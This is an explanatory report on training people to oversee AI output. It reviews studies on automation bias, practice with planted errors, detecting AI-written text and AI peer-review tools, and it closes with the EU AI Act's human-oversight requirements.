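Experiencing a failure has a stronger effect than hearing that failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. All the students had practised finding faults by hand and heard a warning that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid overlooked two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers afterwards told these students which faults they had missed. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

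In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The next time the aid failed to raise an alarm, the two groups missed the fault at similar rates (22% and 18%), probably because the warned group had learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training.

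The practice did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the repair it recommended, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, participants who had trained on wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm.

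An agent can state something false or leave something out. If a firm plants only wrong figures in its practice reports, staff may learn to recalculate figures but remain just as likely to overlook a missing clause. The reports would need examples of each kind of error that matters, including omissions, which are harder to plant convincingly.

A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to recognize the error. Students who rejected the diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings across the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it, so some students were already in the habit of checking carefully.

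The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. The spacecraft results partly support this, since the warning did little and practice with one kind of failure did not help with the other. But practice cut the share of people who overlooked the first missed alarm by more than 60 percentage points. Planted errors may not remove the problem, but they can greatly reduce it for the kind of error people have practised on.

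Practice can also teach people to work out what is wrong. *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes HypoCompass, a system in which beginner programmers act as teaching assistants to an AI playing a student who has written a faulty program. The beginner writes tests that might expose the fault, then chooses among several explanations, each describing a different bug. If the explanation is right, the AI student corrects the program; otherwise it replies that it is confused and points to what the program actually does.

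Vessey saw novice programmers settle early on one explanation, and this exercise targets that habit. The beginners had to compare explanations and learned immediately when they had picked the wrong one. They did not have to write the repairs, so the exercise trained verification more than production.

Nineteen beginners practised on six faulty programs in a session of about an hour. Their test scores rose by 11.7% and they finished 13.6% faster. Scores improved more on questions about what was wrong with a program (15.8%) than on questions about which tests to add (6.1%). An AI had written the faults in the exercises and people had written those in the tests, so some of the learning seems to have carried over to new bugs.

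The study had no comparison group, and taking a similar test twice could by itself raise scores. The beginners' confidence in their debugging rose by 15%, so they may have gained at least as much confidence as skill. The researchers also chose problems that the beginners had already seen so that they wouldn't have to understand a new program first, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work does have to.

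AI is making exercises with planted errors faster to produce. An instructor needed about 15 minutes to check and edit a full AI-generated set, compared with about an hour for a teaching assistant to write one. But about one item in ten was unusable as generated, so someone who knew the subject still had to check the exercises.

### Recognising AI text is a different skill

Feedback can help people learn to spot AI writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not, which is only slightly better than guessing. The feedback group kept improving over the 17 pairs, while the other group did not.

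Feedback improved people's accuracy and corrected their beliefs. Most people found the AI texts easier to read, but assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, they made the most mistakes when they were most confident, but with feedback they were usually right when they were highly confident. How often people used AI in daily life made no difference.

Exposure seemed to matter much more in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), which compared five people who often used AI for writing and editing with four who rarely or never did. Among 60 English articles, the frequent users identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. The others identified 56.7% and mislabeled about 52%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. Over 300 articles, the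 majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong once, although nobody had told them which answers were correct.

The two studies probably disagree because using AI often and editing its prose closely are different kinds of experience. Russell and colleagues recruited four of their five frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of one excellent performer, so the group may be better at spotting AI text than frequent users in general. One member of this group treated informal wording as a sign of a human author. This worked until OpenAI released o1-pro, which writes more casually, and the reviewer identified only 16.7% of its articles as AI-generated.

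Recognising AI text is a different skill from finding errors in it. A reviewer who has just received an agent's report already knows that an AI wrote it, and a sentence that sounds machine-written can still be true. Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were factually accurate. Their experiments do support the claim that quick feedback can replace a false belief about AI with a better one within an hour. It is unknown whether people would learn to spot wrong figures as quickly, and this may well be harder, since a wrong figure need not look different from a right one.

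### Checking habits and knowledge of the subject

Many people have already taken in the advice to check AI output. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, analysed 313 questionnaires completed by university students across China in July and August 2026. Of these students, 91.6% agreed that they verified AI output, but 74.4% said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy, and 89.1% said they had become more efficient.

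These are students' opinions of themselves, and the two questions measure different things. A student who was already good at judging answers could honestly report checking everything and improving little. Still, interviews with 18 of the students suggest that some people check answers without trusting their own judgment. One student, who consulted authoritative sources for data and citations, said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

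One student who had been given invented references now asked the AI for a link to each paper, then confirmed that the paper existed. This narrow check needs no knowledge of the field. Another student treated agreement between different AI tools as confirmation, which is weaker evidence because the tools may share a mistake. A third had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field.

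Knowing how AI fails therefore seems to help a reviewer decide where to look, while knowing the subject helps her judge whether what she finds is wrong. The NASA scientists knew their subject but overlooked invented citations until a checklist prompted them to look. The marketing staff who reviewed an AI's data analysis were clearly warned that it made mistakes, but still missed many flaws.

None of the training experiments taught people the subject. A fair comparison would give each group of non-experts the same few hours of one kind of help, either a lesson on AI failures, practice on planted errors with feedback, or a short course in the subject, and then have every group review the same agent reports. The short course might do surprisingly well if it focused on what sound work must contain. For example, a treasurer can learn that an employee costs more than her salary without knowing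 how to run a payroll.

### Tools that look for errors

With a good enough tool, a reviewer might not need to know where to look. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting important passages. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

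| System | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Comments made on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors, so they missed different ones, and using several is a good way to miss fewer. A single general model cost a few cents per error caught. Refine.ink cost almost nine dollars per error, but it caught more errors that no other system caught.

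The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured, and no system flagged their absence. Omissions are also the errors that a non-expert is least likely to notice. A written checklist would help both her and the tool, since anyone can answer a question like "Does the paper say whether the study was registered in advance?"

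Litvak did not measure false alarms. If each catch came from one comment, only about one in seven of the best system's 512 comments pointed to a planted error. The others may describe real weaknesses in the original papers or problems that don't exist, and nobody checked which. Litvak reports that AI models do invent faults. Using all 11 versions he tested to catch all 93 errors would have meant reading 3,641 comments, or about 364 for each paper, many of them presumably repeats.

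The catch rates are also approximate. An AI judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its judgments. No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the experiment cannot show how 71 compares with what a psychologist would catch. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer models may catch more.

### Who judges the flags?

When a tool flags a possible error, someone still has to decide whether the flag is right, and the reviewers who most need the tool may be the least able to decide. Suppose an agent's report makes 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and a tool flags seven of the wrong claims and 14 of the correct ones. Assume for simplicity that an expert correctly judges every claim she reads.

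| What happens to the 21 flags | Errors corrected, of 10 | Sound claims changed, of 90 | Claims an expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer ignores them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reviewer accepts them all | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| The reviewer guesses, accepting half | 3 or 4 | 7 | 0 |
| An expert judges the flagged claims | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| An expert reads the whole report instead | 10 | 0 | 100 |

A reviewer who accepts every flag makes twice as many needless changes as corrections, and some of those changes will make a true claim false. She can best use the tool to decide what to send to an expert, who then reads about a fifth of the report. This also lets the expert cover more reports in a firm where few people can still judge the work.

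A non-expert can check some flags herself. If a tool reports that a column does not add up or that a cited rule does not exist, she can redo the sum or look up the rule. She can't judge a flag that the method doesn't suit the data, and asking another AI may not resolve it. Agents failed to find the label leak for the two novices in the hiring exercise, and every system in Litvak's experiment missed the same seven errors.

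A tool that flags few errors can also mislead reviewers. Mammography readers caught far fewer cancers when their software had failed to mark them, and a non-expert who sees no flags has even less reason to keep looking. Tools could reduce this risk by listing what they checked and what they could not check, so that reviewers don't assume a report without flags is sound.

### What the EU AI Act requires

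The EU AI Act will soon require some organisations to assign AI oversight to competent people. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone should get credit. An agent that sorts CVs for an employer would normally count as high-risk, but one that prices a family trip would not.

Article 14 mainly requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before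 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. An untrained employee who misses an error has therefore not broken this rule herself, but her employer may have.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

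The Act doesn't say how much competence is necessary or how to measure it. Its introductory recitals mention "an adequate level of AI literacy", which is closer to knowledge of AI failures than to knowledge of recruitment or lending. An employer might therefore try to meet the requirement with a course that tells staff about automation bias. But in the simulated spacecraft study, four in five of the students who had only heard that their aid could fail overlooked its first failure. An employer who wanted better evidence of competence could plant several kinds of errors, including omissions, in the system's output and record each overseer's catch rate and false alarm rate.
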